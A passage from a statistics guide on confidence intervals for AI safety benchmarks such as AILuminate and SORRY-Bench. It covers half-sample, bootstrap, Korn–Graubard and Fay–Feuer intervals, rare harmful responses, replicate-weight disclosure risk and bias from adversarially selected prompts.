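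The theorem concerns the bootstrap, but half-samples have the same problem. Suppose a model has a true rate of 5% in all 12 AILuminate categories. Each observed rate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the highest of the 12 is about 6.1% on average. A half-sample has half as many prompts in each category, so the rates vary more and the highest is about 6.6% on average. The half-sample deviations include this upward shift as well as sampling error, so the standard error is at least a fifth too large. The interval is also centred about a point too high, because the observed maximum tends to be higher than the true one.

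Fang and Santos propose a modified resampling scheme that remains consistent. For a benchmark with 12 categories, a simpler method is to calculate a 99.6% interval for each category. If each interval is accurate, all 12 contain their true rates with at least about 95% confidence. The true worst rate then lies between the highest of the 12 lower limits and the highest of the 12 upper limits, even when the evaluator can't tell which category is worst.

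### What theory says about the methods

Krewski and Rao (1981), in *Inference From Stratified Samples*, prove that linearization, the jackknife and balanced half-samples all give consistent variance estimates for smooth scores, such as ratios, as the number of strata grows. The result covers multistage samples if the first-stage units are drawn with replacement. Kolenikov lists the main conditions as a limited number of units per stratum, no stratum keeping a large share of the weight, and a score that is a smooth function of averages.

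A safety benchmark meets these conditions only if its prompts are divided into enough strata. AILuminate's 12 hazard categories are too few, but treating each of 6,000 pairs of prompts as a stratum gives every stratum a tiny weight, which makes the theorem a reasonable guide. The prompts must still be independent draws, and no variance method can guarantee that.

The theorem doesn't rank the three methods. In a 1974 comparison, Leslie Kish and Martin Frankel found that linearization gave the most stable variance estimates and half-samples the least stable, with the jackknife in between. Kovar and colleagues report that the order was reversed for confidence intervals, where the half-sample intervals came closest to the t distribution. A later result by Jon Rao and C. F. Jeff Wu partly explains why half-samples differ from the other two methods. With two units per stratum, the jackknife and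 linearization agree even to the next order of approximation, but half-samples don't agree with them at that order. In the ratio example, the jackknife also gives 0.057.

### A simulation with wage data

Paben tested the methods on average hourly wages, which are ratios of total pay to total hours. The study combined survey data from 16 localities into one artificial metropolitan area and drew 100 samples from it, choosing businesses and then jobs, as the survey normally does. The table shows how far the average standard error was from the actual error over the 100 samples, with f = 0.5 for Fay's method.

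| Wage estimates | Average number of sampled jobs | Linearization | Half-samples | Fay's method | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 broad occupational groups | 241 | −4% | −3% | −5% | −5% |
| 76 groups by occupation and job level | 31 | −11% | +7% | −9% | −1% |
| Highest job level | 5 | −21% | +18% | −16% | −7% |

The choice of method made almost no difference for large groups, but for small groups linearization underestimated the error and half-samples overestimated it. Paben suggests that linearization gave low estimates because it leaves out the higher-order terms, and that half-samples gave high ones because the weights differ greatly between replicates. The last row describes a single estimate, and with 100 samples the actual error is uncertain by about 7%, so the jackknife's small bias there could be due to chance.

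Linearization was also the steadiest method. For the average wage of all workers, its variance estimates had a typical error of 26%, compared with 57% for each of the other three methods. Before replicating, Paben put the many businesses in each stratum into two groups, which reduces them to one contrast, while linearization used each business separately. This difference probably explains much of the gap.

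The study doesn't report coverage, meaning how often the intervals contained the true wage. Its results suggest that any of the methods would work for a safety ratio based on many harmful responses. With few harmful responses, half-samples would tend to err toward wider intervals.

### The survey bootstrap

Most safety researchers would use a bootstrap instead. With two units per stratum, redrawing both gives only half the correct variance on average. Rao and Wu's rescaled bootstrap draws one unit fewer than the stratum contains and raises the weights to compensate. With two units, it draws one and doubles its weight, which gives a random half-sample. Balanced half-samples are therefore a more efficient form of this bootstrap for such designs, a connection Kolenikov also notes.

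The simulation by Iparragirre and colleagues therefore tests half-samples indirectly. They created populations of 100,000 people in five strata, each with 20 clusters, and drew 2, 4, 8 or 10 clusters per stratum. The samples had about 1,700 or 3,400 people. They drew 500 samples for each setting and used 1,000 bootstrap replicates per sample.

The rescaled bootstrap and the jackknife gave almost identical results, with coverage close to the intended 90%, 95% and 99%. A bootstrap that redrew all the clusters in a stratum without rescaling had lower coverage, especially with two clusters per stratum. An ordinary bootstrap of individual people, which ignored both strata and clusters, had the lowest coverage, and it fell further when the samples were larger. Resampling single prompts when many share a seed also ignores clustering.

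Comparisons of two models on one sample were an exception. When the two models were equally good, the ordinary bootstrap came closest to the correct false-alarm rate. Iparragirre and colleagues suspect that the clusters affected both models equally, so the effect cancelled in the difference. An evaluator can't count on this, because a family of prompts built on one jailbreak may affect only one of the models.

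In Rao and Wu's simulations, which Kolenikov summarizes, two-sided intervals performed acceptably with linearization, the jackknife or the bootstrap, and using more than 100 bootstrap resamples brought little improvement. But one-sided intervals for ratios and correlations had substantial coverage errors, so grades based on such intervals may be unreliable. For these intervals, the best method was the rescaled bootstrap that draws one fewer unit from each stratum than the stratum's sample contains.

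Whether a score is above a grade boundary is a one-sided question. In the ratio example, the two-sided interval includes the boundary of 0.5, but the one-sided 95% lower limit with three degrees of freedom is 0.51. An evaluator could therefore rule out a grade of Very Good with the one-sided limit but not with the two-sided interval. The one-sided limit depends on the shape of a single tail, which a standard error doesn't describe, so a result this close to the boundary shouldn't decide a grade.

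Linearization is usually the best choice for a single ratio computed from a complete file of labels, since it uses every label and needs no random division. Half-samples become more attractive when an evaluator has dozens of different scores, or when the people who want the error bars can't see the prompts.

### Error bars for a confidential benchmark

Survey offices often have to hide which town or neighbourhood each person comes from to protect the people in their samples. Without this information, outsiders can't apply the usual variance formulas. Many offices therefore add replicate weights to their public files, with one column for each half-sample or other replicate. *Design-Based Variance Estimation for Modern Heterogeneity-Robust Difference-in-Differences Estimators* lists the American Community Survey and the Current Population Survey among the surveys that commonly provide these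 weights. The user runs the same calculation once with the main weights and once with each replicate column. Chauvet (2025), in *A review of bootstrap methods for survey sampling*, points out that users of bootstrap weights need no other information to calculate an error bar.

MLCommons could do the same for AILuminate. A public file would have one row for each of the 12,000 secret prompts, with the label for every tested system and the replicate weights, but without the text. Anyone could then compute an error bar for a ratio between any two systems, or for an overall score with different category weights. MLCommons would decide once which prompts belong together, so users couldn't accidentally separate variants of the same seed.

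However, replicate weights can reveal the groups they were meant to conceal. Lu and Sitter (2006), in *Disclosure Risk and Variance Estimation*, noticed that people from the same sampling unit have the same pattern of changes across the replicate columns. They took a public US health survey with 42 sets of Fay weights and ran a standard clustering procedure on these patterns. When they gave it the correct number of units, it assigned everyone to the right unit, even after they added random noise to the weights.

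Bootstrap weights offered no better protection. In a numerical study, Lu and Sitter assigned 28% of people to the wrong unit using three columns of ordinary bootstrap weights, but 1.5% using five. Another statistician had proposed averaging 20 bootstrap resamples into each column as a safeguard, but three columns were then enough to assign everyone correctly.

For a benchmark, the danger depends on the size of the units. If MLCommons used two halves per hazard, 500 prompts would share each pattern, and outsiders could learn almost nothing from the weights. If each unit were a single family, they could see which rows came from the same seed. The prompt text would still be secret, but a developer who had recorded the prompts sent to its own system might be able to match them to rows through their labels, and then learn which families competing systems fail on.

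Lu and Sitter address this by swapping some people between units before creating the weights, choosing pairs with similar characteristics so that the variances barely change. They tested the method on 6,217 people from the same health survey. In the best version, swapping at least 10% of each unit changed the variances of 28 other measurements by about 0.4% on average, and swapping 40% changed them by about 4%. Swapping prompts between families would be riskier, because it separates variants whose similarity the error bar should account for.

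MLCommons could avoid most of these risks by publishing counts instead of rows. For each system, it would list the number of unsafe responses in each half of each hazard, 24 numbers in total, using the same halves for every system. These counts are enough to calculate half-sample error bars for overall scores, differences and AILuminate's relative ratio. MLCommons could get a much steadier standard error by publishing counts for thirteen different random divisions, or 312 numbers per system, still without releasing a label for any single prompt.

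## When harmful completions are rare

If a model gives no harmful responses, every half-sample scores zero, the same as the full sample, so the standard error is also zero. The interval runs from 0% to 0% whether the benchmark has ten prompts or 12,000. Random pairs, Fay's method, the stratified formula and the bootstrap all give the same result because the labels don't vary.

A score of zero still limits how high the true rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is π and the n prompts are independent, the chance of no harmful responses is (1 − π)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for π gives the exact one-sided 95% upper limit:

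upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The formula is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this "rule of 3" as the standard way to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared during a drug's development.

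| Prompts, none with a harmful response | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 10 (one SORRY-Bench category) | 26% |
| 440 (all SORRY-Bench base prompts) | 0.68% |
| 1,000 (one AILuminate category) | 0.30% |
| 12,000 (all of AILuminate) | 0.025% |

The limit still holds if some prompts are more likely than others to draw a harmful response, because for a given average rate, the chance of seeing no harmful responses is highest when all prompts have the same rate.

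Carter and Woolson also use the formula to plan trials. For example, a cancer drug causes hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take an added treatment and none loses hearing, the trial can rule out a 31% rate with 90% confidence. By the same formula, an evaluator needs 2,995 prompts with no harmful responses to show with 95% confidence that a model's harmful response rate is below 0.1%.

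AILuminate has only 1,000 prompts per hazard, so even a perfect result can't show that a system's rate of harmful responses for one hazard is below the 0.1% required for an Excellent grade. One harmful response in 1,000 is exactly 0.1%, which qualifies as Excellent under the grading table in Ghosh and colleagues' paper but not under the rule on MLCommons' website, where the rate must be less than 0.1%. A system with a true rate of 0.3% would earn an Excellent for that hazard about 20% of the time under the paper's rule and 5% under the website's.

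### Six harmful responses in 12,000

A few harmful responses are usually enough to make the half-sample standard error nonzero, but the interval can still be misleading. Suppose a system gives six harmful responses to AILuminate's 12,000 equally weighted prompts, a rate of 0.05%. If the evaluator randomly pairs the prompts within each category, the six harmful responses will almost certainly fall into different pairs. The standard error is then √6 / 12,000, or 0.020 percentage points, and the normal 95% interval runs from 0.010% to 0.090%, which makes the system appear safely below the 0.1% threshold.

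The exact interval doesn't support this, because it includes the threshold. When harmful responses are rare and independent, their number closely follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count. The lower limit is the expected count at which six or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the expected count at which six or fewer would. These limits are 2.20 and 13.06, or rates of 0.018% and 0.109%.

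The upper end of the normal interval is too low because the calculation uses the same standard error for every possible true rate. At a true rate of 0.1%, the benchmark would produce 12 harmful responses on average, and the standard error would be 0.029 points instead of 0.020. Six or fewer would occur 4.6% of the time, but the normal calculation gives 0.7%. Using a t distribution raises the upper end only to 0.094%, because six disagreeing pairs provide about 12 effective degrees of freedom.

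Six harmful responses are a borderline result even with exact methods. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.0987%, just below the threshold. With five harmful responses, the two-sided interval would also end below it, at 0.097%.

With two halves per category, the standard error also depends on how the shuffle splits the responses. Each harmful response changes the overall score by 1/12,000, so the variance is the squared difference between the two halves' counts of harmful responses, summed across categories and divided by 12,000². The table uses a t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom.

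| Where the six harmful responses fall | Standard error (points) | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six different categories | 0.020 | 0.094% |
| Two in one category and in the same half, four in other categories | 0.024 | 0.101% |
| Two in one category but in opposite halves, four in other categories | 0.017 | 0.086% |
| All in one category, three in each half | 0 | 0.050% |

The second and third rows describe the same labels, and the two outcomes are about equally likely, so whether the interval includes the threshold depends on chance. If all six harmful responses are in one category, there is a 31% chance that they divide evenly between the halves, which makes the standard error zero.

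### How often the usual intervals fail

Bowyer and colleagues tested several intervals on small simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 data sets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For all 80,000 data sets, they calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

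With 100 questions, 95% central-limit intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also had less than 95% coverage, even with 10,000 resamples per data set. In real tests with 15 or 20 questions, both methods gave zero-width intervals for models that got everything right or everything wrong, and some central-limit intervals extended outside the 0–100% range. For a rare outcome, the central-limit interval extends below 0% whenever it is based on one, two or three harmful responses.

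The loss of coverage can be much larger for a safe model than in the simulations, where most of the rates were far from zero. Suppose a model's true rate in an AILuminate category is 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 prompts produces a harmful response, in which case the normal interval has zero width and misses the true rate. Coverage is therefore only 63%, even though the sample is ten times as large as the largest in the simulations. Coverage depends on the expected number of harmful responses, which is one in this example.

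Bowyer and colleagues explain that a t distribution doesn't solve the problem because it assumes the estimated variance is independent of the average, and for yes-or-no results the two are linked. A model that happens to give few harmful responses gets both a low score and a narrow interval. In their comparisons of two models, t intervals had better coverage, but on the smallest data sets they were more than 100 percentage points wide.

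They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval recalculates the standard error for each candidate rate, which the normal interval does not do. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the test. After x harmful responses to n prompts, the distribution of the rate is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Both methods had close to the intended coverage at all sample sizes. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

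| 95% interval | 0 of 1,000 | 6 of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-samples of random pairs, normal | 0% to 0% | 0.010% to 0.090% |
| Bootstrap of single prompts | 0% to 0% | 0.017% to 0.092% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.37% | 0.018% to 0.109% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.38% | 0.023% to 0.109% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.003% to 0.37% | 0.023% to 0.109% |

The last three methods give nearly identical upper limits, and the upper limit matters most for safety. For zero harmful responses, it is 0.37% instead of the earlier 0.30% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% in each tail. For the six harmful responses, the bootstrap is no better than half-samples.

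The uniform prior can inflate the estimated rate of harmful responses on a benchmark with categories. Bowyer and colleagues advise treating subtasks separately, because questions from different subtasks don't come from one common distribution. If an evaluator gives each of the 12 hazards its own uniform prior and then averages the results, each prior acts roughly like one extra harmful response. The estimate for the system with six harmful responses rises from 0.05% to 0.15%, with an interval from 0.09% to 0.23%. A system with no harmful responses gets an estimate of 0.1%. A single prior for the overall rate avoids this, as does a mixed model that estimates how much the category rates vary.

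### Korn–Graubard intervals for related prompts

The exact interval treats all 12,000 prompts as independent. If the six harmful responses come from only two seed prompts, with three variants of each, the evaluator has evidence of two separate failures, and an interval based on six independent failures is too narrow.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in related groups. On small data sets, both the ordinary and the clustered standard error gave intervals with too little coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. Survey statisticians have used a non-Bayesian method for this case since the 1990s, although Bowyer and colleagues knew of none that was readily available. Graubard and Korn (1998) adapted the exact binomial interval to samples with clusters and strata in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive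 counts*, and applied it to HIV infection and cocaine use in US health surveys.

Ward (2019), in *kg nchs*, gives the calculation as used by the National Center for Health Statistics. The first step is to convert the estimated variance into an effective sample size:

n* = p(1 − p) / variance × (t for n − 1 degrees of freedom / t for the design's degrees of freedom)²

The evaluator then puts n* prompts and n*p harmful responses into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which also works when these counts aren't whole numbers. The evaluator can estimate the variance from half-samples, and the binomial distribution makes the interval asymmetric.

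In the example with two seeds, suppose that all families are the same size and that the evaluator pairs whole families. If the two failing families are in different pairs, the standard error is √(3² + 3²) / 12,000, or 0.035 points. With over 1,000 pairs of families, the t adjustment is negligible, and the effective sample size is about 4,000 prompts with two harmful responses. The Korn–Graubard interval is 0.006% to 0.18%, while the normal interval is −0.02% to 0.12%. A variance estimate from two failing families is still rough, because one more or one fewer failing family would change it by half.

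The method also makes the division into halves less important. In the earlier case where two of the six harmful responses share a category, the upper limit is 0.13% if they fall in the same half. If they fall in opposite halves, the effective sample size exceeds 12,000, so under the Center's rules the actual number of prompts is used instead, and the upper limit is 0.11%. Both intervals include the threshold.

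Parker, Talih and Malec (2017) set out these rules in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*. The Center requires Korn–Graubard intervals for survey proportions because normal intervals often fall short of their stated coverage when a proportion is near 0% or 100%. It also sends any estimate with fewer than eight degrees of freedom to a statistician for review, since the variance estimate then has a typical error of more than 50%. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* similarly uses an effective sample size for the Wilson interval.

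With no harmful responses, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined. The Center then uses the actual sample size and again requires a review. In one of Ward's examples, none of 376 doctor's visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44 involved congestive heart failure, and the interval's upper limit is 0.98%. This is the ordinary two-sided binomial limit, which doesn't account for the sample including several visits to the same doctor.

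A safety evaluator can get a better limit by using the correlation within families from other systems' results. For example, the invented AILuminate category from earlier has 200 seeds, five variants of each and a correlation of 0.3. Its design effect is 2.2, so the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 455 independent ones, and the one-sided limit for zero harmful responses rises from 0.30% to 0.66%. If no such correlation is available, the evaluator can count each family as one prompt, which gives a limit of 1.5%. This limit is valid for any correlation as long as the families are independent, because a whole family is never more likely to be free of harmful responses than a single prompt is.

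### Unequal category weights

In Graubard and Korn's limited simulations, their interval had better coverage than the normal interval and two others. Statisticians in New Zealand wanted to use it for a 1999 gambling survey, which estimated that 1.3% of people were problem gamblers and 0.5% were pathological gamblers. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* explains their concern that the survey's weights varied widely and its clusters were much smaller than those in the simulations.

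Unequal weights cause a similar problem for a safety benchmark. The company in the earlier example puts half the weight on one AILuminate category and divides the rest equally among the other eleven. If a system gives no harmful responses, the binomial limit for all 12,000 prompts is 0.025%. But the limit for the heavily weighted category alone is 0.30%, and half of that is 0.15%. The weighted rate could therefore be six times the pooled limit. The Korn–Graubard interval would not show this, because it also uses all 12,000 prompts when the count is zero.

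Health statisticians have the same difficulty with age-adjusted death rates, which give each age group a fixed weight. According to Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, an exact interval exists for a plain sum of Poisson counts, but none is known for a weighted sum. The most cautious of the approximations they compare comes from Michael Fay and Eric Feuer. (Michael Fay is not the Robert Fay of Fay's method.)

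Let u_h = W_h / n_h be the amount that one harmful response in category h adds to the score, and let x_h be the number of harmful responses there. The score is y = Σ u_h x_h, and its estimated variance is v = Σ u_h² x_h. The lower limit is the 2.5% point of a gamma distribution with mean y and variance v. For the upper limit, Fay and Feuer add one imaginary harmful response in the category with the largest u_h, written u, and take the 97.5% point of a gamma distribution with mean y + u and variance v + u². With zero harmful responses, the company's one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.15%, the same as in the calculation above.

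The difference remains large when there are some harmful responses. Suppose all six are in categories with little weight, so that the company's score is 0.027%. With random pairs, the normal interval ends at 0.05%. The Korn–Graubard interval ends at 0.08%, and the Fay–Feuer interval at 0.21%. Only the Fay–Feuer interval allows for harmful responses that could easily have occurred in the most important category but didn't.

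Nobody has proved that Fay–Feuer intervals always have enough coverage. Talih and colleagues tested them on simulated populations with an average of 10 or 20 deaths and on simulations based on US county death rates. Their coverage was always at least 95%, while three narrower variants sometimes fell below that. Low coverage is more likely when the weights vary widely, as the company's do, so the wider Fay–Feuer interval is the safer choice.

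The Fay–Feuer interval assumes that harmful responses occur independently, so it doesn't account for families of related prompts. If there were no harmful responses and each category had 200 families, the company could count each family as one prompt, which would raise the upper limit from 0.15% to 0.74%.

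## Curated prompts and prompts chosen because they break a model

Every error bar so far treats the prompts as random draws from a larger supply, but benchmark makers rarely choose prompts that way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used no other method. The most common sources were items the makers wrote themselves (43.3%) and items from earlier benchmarks (42.6%). Half-samples give a standard error for any of these benchmarks, even if there is no larger population of prompts for it to describe.

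### What stratified sampling requires

A survey sampler starts from a sampling frame, which lists every item that could be drawn. For stratified sampling, each item must belong to exactly one stratum and have a known chance of selection above zero. If a sampled item had a one-in-ten chance, the sampler counts it ten times, because it stands for about ten items on the list. Weighting can't make up for items that had no chance of selection.

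The draws must also be independent, both within and across strata, and each stratum needs at least two of them.

How well a benchmark meets these conditions depends on how its prompts got there:

| Origin of the prompts | Chance of selection | What an error bar can describe |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from a recorded pool | Known | The pool |
| Written by hand | Undefined | Other prompts the same writers might have produced, by assumption |
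| Quality filter, then a random draw | Known after the filter, zero for rejected prompts | The filtered pool |
| Kept because a model failed on them | Zero for every prompt that model handled safely | Prompts that break that model |
| Adapted to each model | Different for each model | The harmful goals behind the prompts, if those are a random draw |

Someone who writes ten prompts about fraud isn't drawing them from a list, so the prompts have no selection probabilities. They aren't independent either. Writers try not to repeat themselves, which spreads the prompts more evenly than a random draw would and makes the half-sample standard error too large. But writers also reuse favourite scenarios and phrases, often across several categories, which makes the standard error too small. Nobody can tell from the labels alone which effect is stronger.

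A quality filter causes less trouble if it applies a fixed rule to every prompt. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Japanese test of medical ethics built from 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Five models wrote 3,350 harmful questions, and the researchers kept the 1,935 that at least two of five other models refused to answer. They used seven persuasion strategies to turn these into about 50,000 conversations, then drew five at random for every combination of guideline and strategy, 2,345 in all. This last step is close to textbook stratified sampling, with 469 strata and five draws in each, although conversations in different strata can share a question. An error bar for this benchmark describes the filtered pool, which excludes every question that four or five of the filtering models answered.

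The filter may also favour Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which helped choose the questions and were among the 22 models tested. If the five filtering models had refused equally often and independently, keeping 1,935 of 3,350 questions would imply that each refused about 35% of all the questions but 50% of those kept. An outside model with the same overall refusal rate would refuse only 35% of the kept questions. Rewriting the questions as conversations probably weakens this advantage, but the random draw at the end can't remove it.

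### The fixed benchmark and the wider population

When an evaluator runs all 440 base prompts of SORRY-Bench and wants to know the model's rate on exactly those prompts, the prompt-sampling error is zero because no other prompts could have been drawn. Any remaining uncertainty comes from the judge and from randomness in the responses.

NIST calls performance on the fixed set benchmark accuracy and performance on all potential items of the same kind generalized accuracy. In the 1966 report by the National Center for Health Statistics, McCarthy gives the survey version of this distinction. If a sampler draws n items at random from a finite population of N, the variance of their average is

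variance = (1 − n/N) S² / n

where S² is the variance among all N items. The factor in parentheses is the finite population correction. It falls to zero when the sample includes the whole population, and it is 1 when the population is infinite. McCarthy notes that the correction is the only formal difference between describing a finite population and drawing conclusions about an infinite one behind it.

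The half-sample standard error for a complete benchmark therefore describes generalized accuracy. Even without a wider population, it also tells a tester who runs a random half of each category to save money about how far the resulting score will typically be from the full score. The earlier invented SORRY-Bench model had a standard error of 1.9 points, so the typical error from running 220 of the 440 prompts is also about 1.9 points.

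Comparing two models raises the same choice. If each model answers every prompt the same way each time, any difference between their benchmark scores is real for that benchmark, even if it comes from a single prompt. Cochran, whom McCarthy quotes, argued that whether two finite groups have exactly equal averages is rarely of scientific interest, and recommended leaving out the correction when comparing them. McCarthy replied that two infinite populations would rarely have identical averages either.

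The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change the conclusion of a model comparison. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's 2026 study, points out that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### AILuminate's random draw

AILuminate combines a hand-picked pool with a random draw. According to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons had more than 25 candidate suppliers, invited six to submit full proposals and chose three after scoring the proposals and holding interviews. MLCommons then drew the official and practice sets at random from the prompts these suppliers wrote.

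If the pool consists of just these two sets, the official set is half of it, so the finite population correction is ½ and the standard error is multiplied by √½, or 0.71. In the earlier invented example, with category rates of 1% and 10%, the standard error is 0.139 points for an unlimited supply of similar prompts and 0.098 points for the 24,000 prompts in the pool. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts. If they came from the same pool and brought it to 36,000, for example, the factor would be 0.82.

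Few people care about a model's rate on those particular 24,000 prompts, so the larger standard error is usually more useful. The random draw also allows a test for overfitting, because developers can practise on one set but not on the other. If they haven't tuned their system to the practice set, the two scores should differ only by chance. When one set is above the pool's rate, the other is below it by the same amount, so the standard error of the gap is twice 0.098, or about 0.20 points. If a system scored 2.5% on the practice set and 3.1% on the official set, the gap would be about three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce if the prompts are unrelated. This test works regardless of how the suppliers wrote their prompts.

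McCarthy also explains how to include the correction in half-samples. If the sampling fraction is the same in every category, the evaluator multiplies the final variance by 1 − n/N. If the fractions differ, the evaluator multiplies each category weight by the square root of that category's correction when calculating the deviations. In the three-category example, the weighted contrasts, divided by two, were 1.0, 1.5 and −0.4 points. Suppose the 100 prompts in category 1 were half of their pool, those in category 2 were the whole pool and those in category 3 came from a very large pool. Category 2, which contributed the most variance before the correction, would then contribute none. The variance for the combined pool would be 0.5 × 1.0² + 0 × 1.5² + 1 × 0.4² = 0.66, and the standard error would fall from 1.85 to 0.81 points.

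The correction hardly matters for small fractions. Liu and colleagues drew about 5% of their conversations, which lowers the standard error by about 2%.

### Keeping the prompts that broke one model

Developers often collect prompts that broke an existing model, because they learn little from easy prompts. Suppose two models, A and B, each fail on 10% of a pool of 1,000 prompts. Their failures are independent, and each model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. On average, 10 prompts break both models, 90 break only A and 90 break only B. The table shows the scores for different choices of prompts, with standard errors that treat the chosen prompts as draws from a larger supply.

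| Prompts kept | Model A | Model B | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.3 |
| The 100 that broke A | 100% | 10% | +90 | 3.0 |
| The 100 that broke B | 10% | 100% | −90 | 3.0 |
| The 190 that broke either | 53% | 53% | 0 | 7.1 |

With the 100 prompts that broke A, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 84 to 96 points, although the models are equally safe on the full pool. Half-samples of these 100 prompts would give about the same interval. More prompts chosen the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

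The standard error of 3.0 correctly describes how little the gap would vary if the developer wrote another 1,000 prompts and again kept those that broke A. The gap would again be about 90 points, but it doesn't measure a difference in safety, because the selection rule guarantees A's 100%. B's 10% is the share of A's failures that also break B, which is useful if the developer wants to know whether attacks carry over from A to B.

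Keeping the prompts that broke either model allows a fair comparison between A and B, but not between either of them and a third model. Suppose model C fails on 30% of the pool, independently of the other two. It would fail on about 30% of the 190 prompts, so it would look much safer than A and B, which each fail on 53%, even though it fails three times as often as they do on the full pool.

If A's responses vary between runs, running it again on the selected prompts reduces the bias. If every prompt had the same 10% chance of breaking A on each run, the first failures would be due to chance alone, and A's failure rate on the second run would be about 10%. Real models fail more often on some prompts than on others, so a second run usually removes only part of the bias.

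The developer can avoid the problem by keeping a record of the whole pool. For example, the test could include all 100 prompts that broke A and a random 100 of the other 900. Each prompt in the second group had a one-in-nine chance of selection, so it counts nine times. A's rate is then exactly 10%, and B's estimated rate is 10% on average, with a standard error of 2.5 points for the pool. A simple random draw of 200 prompts would reduce B's standard error to 1.9 points, because A's failures are unrelated to B's in this example. But if B failed on 80 of the prompts that broke A and on only 20 of the others, the standard error would be 1.3 points with the weighted test and still 1.9 with the simple draw. Oversampling hard prompts can improve precision when models have similar weaknesses, as long as the test also includes some easier prompts with known chances of selection.

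### Studies of adversarially selected tests

The most detailed evidence on this kind of selection comes from tests of language understanding. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used four datasets and 18 models, which are small by today's standards. Each model served in turn as the adversary, the model used to select questions. The researchers trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the questions, removed the test questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly, and repeated this until each round removed few questions. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

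Filtering with stronger adversaries left questions that were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%.

The filtered tests were also unfair to the adversary, the model used to filter them. When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with one model and then tested another built on the same base, the tested model's rank usually fell by several places and never improved. The two models were trained separately from that base, so the bias doesn't require testing the same model that did the filtering. A company that collects prompts that broke its last model may therefore make its next model look worse than a competitor's if its own two models share a base.

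The rankings of the other models also depended on which adversary did the filtering. Part of this was noise, because scores on the filtered MNLI questions were so close that a few answers could change a model's rank. An ordinary error bar would show this noise, but not how the ranking depends on the choice of adversary. To measure that, an evaluator has to repeat the selection with different adversaries, as Phang and colleagues did.

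The filter also kept more questions with disputed answers. In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each question, and they agreed less on the remaining questions when the adversary was stronger. Safety tests could have a similar problem, since borderline requests that people disagree about may be more likely to count as failures.

Phang and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same bias in tests written by people. For ANLI, crowdworkers wrote questions to fool a particular model, the adversary, and learned immediately whether they had succeeded. In the second and third rounds the adversary was RoBERTa-Large. Most models did no better than guessing on these questions, but a newly trained RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse. If the questions had only been hard for it, it would have done about as well as guessing. The researchers could check only two adversaries this way, so they draw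 no firm conclusion about tests written by people. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure how hard a test is.

Writing questions is different from selecting them because a model fails them. In *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of the rules for software version numbers, three of the four sources of questions were language models. No model did significantly better on questions from its own developer's models than on those from the other two. Gemini scored lower on its own questions (70.0%) than on the others' (83.9%), but the p-value of 0.02 is weak evidence when several models take the same test. A developer that supplies prompts for a benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily gain an advantage, but a safety evaluator would still do well to report results by supplier.

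### Prompts adapted to each model

Some testers revise their prompts in response to the model's answers. AILuminate doesn't include this kind of expert attacker, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that such an attacker would get unsafe answers at a substantially higher rate. They describe a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval in which the effectiveness of prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic revision. Techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others.

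When prompts are adapted to each model, the models no longer answer the same questions, so the prompts can't be the sample. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) suggests defining the attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. This requires the tester to state what counts as a success, how the harmful goals are distributed, and what the attacker may do and with which resources. Two success rates are comparable only if these definitions make the underlying probabilities comparable.

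The measured success rate depends on how many attempts a tester counts. If each independent attempt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. A tester who counts single attempts and another who counts the best of ten would get very different rates for the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new treatment to three-year survival with the old one. A larger sample would estimate the difference more precisely without making it meaningful.

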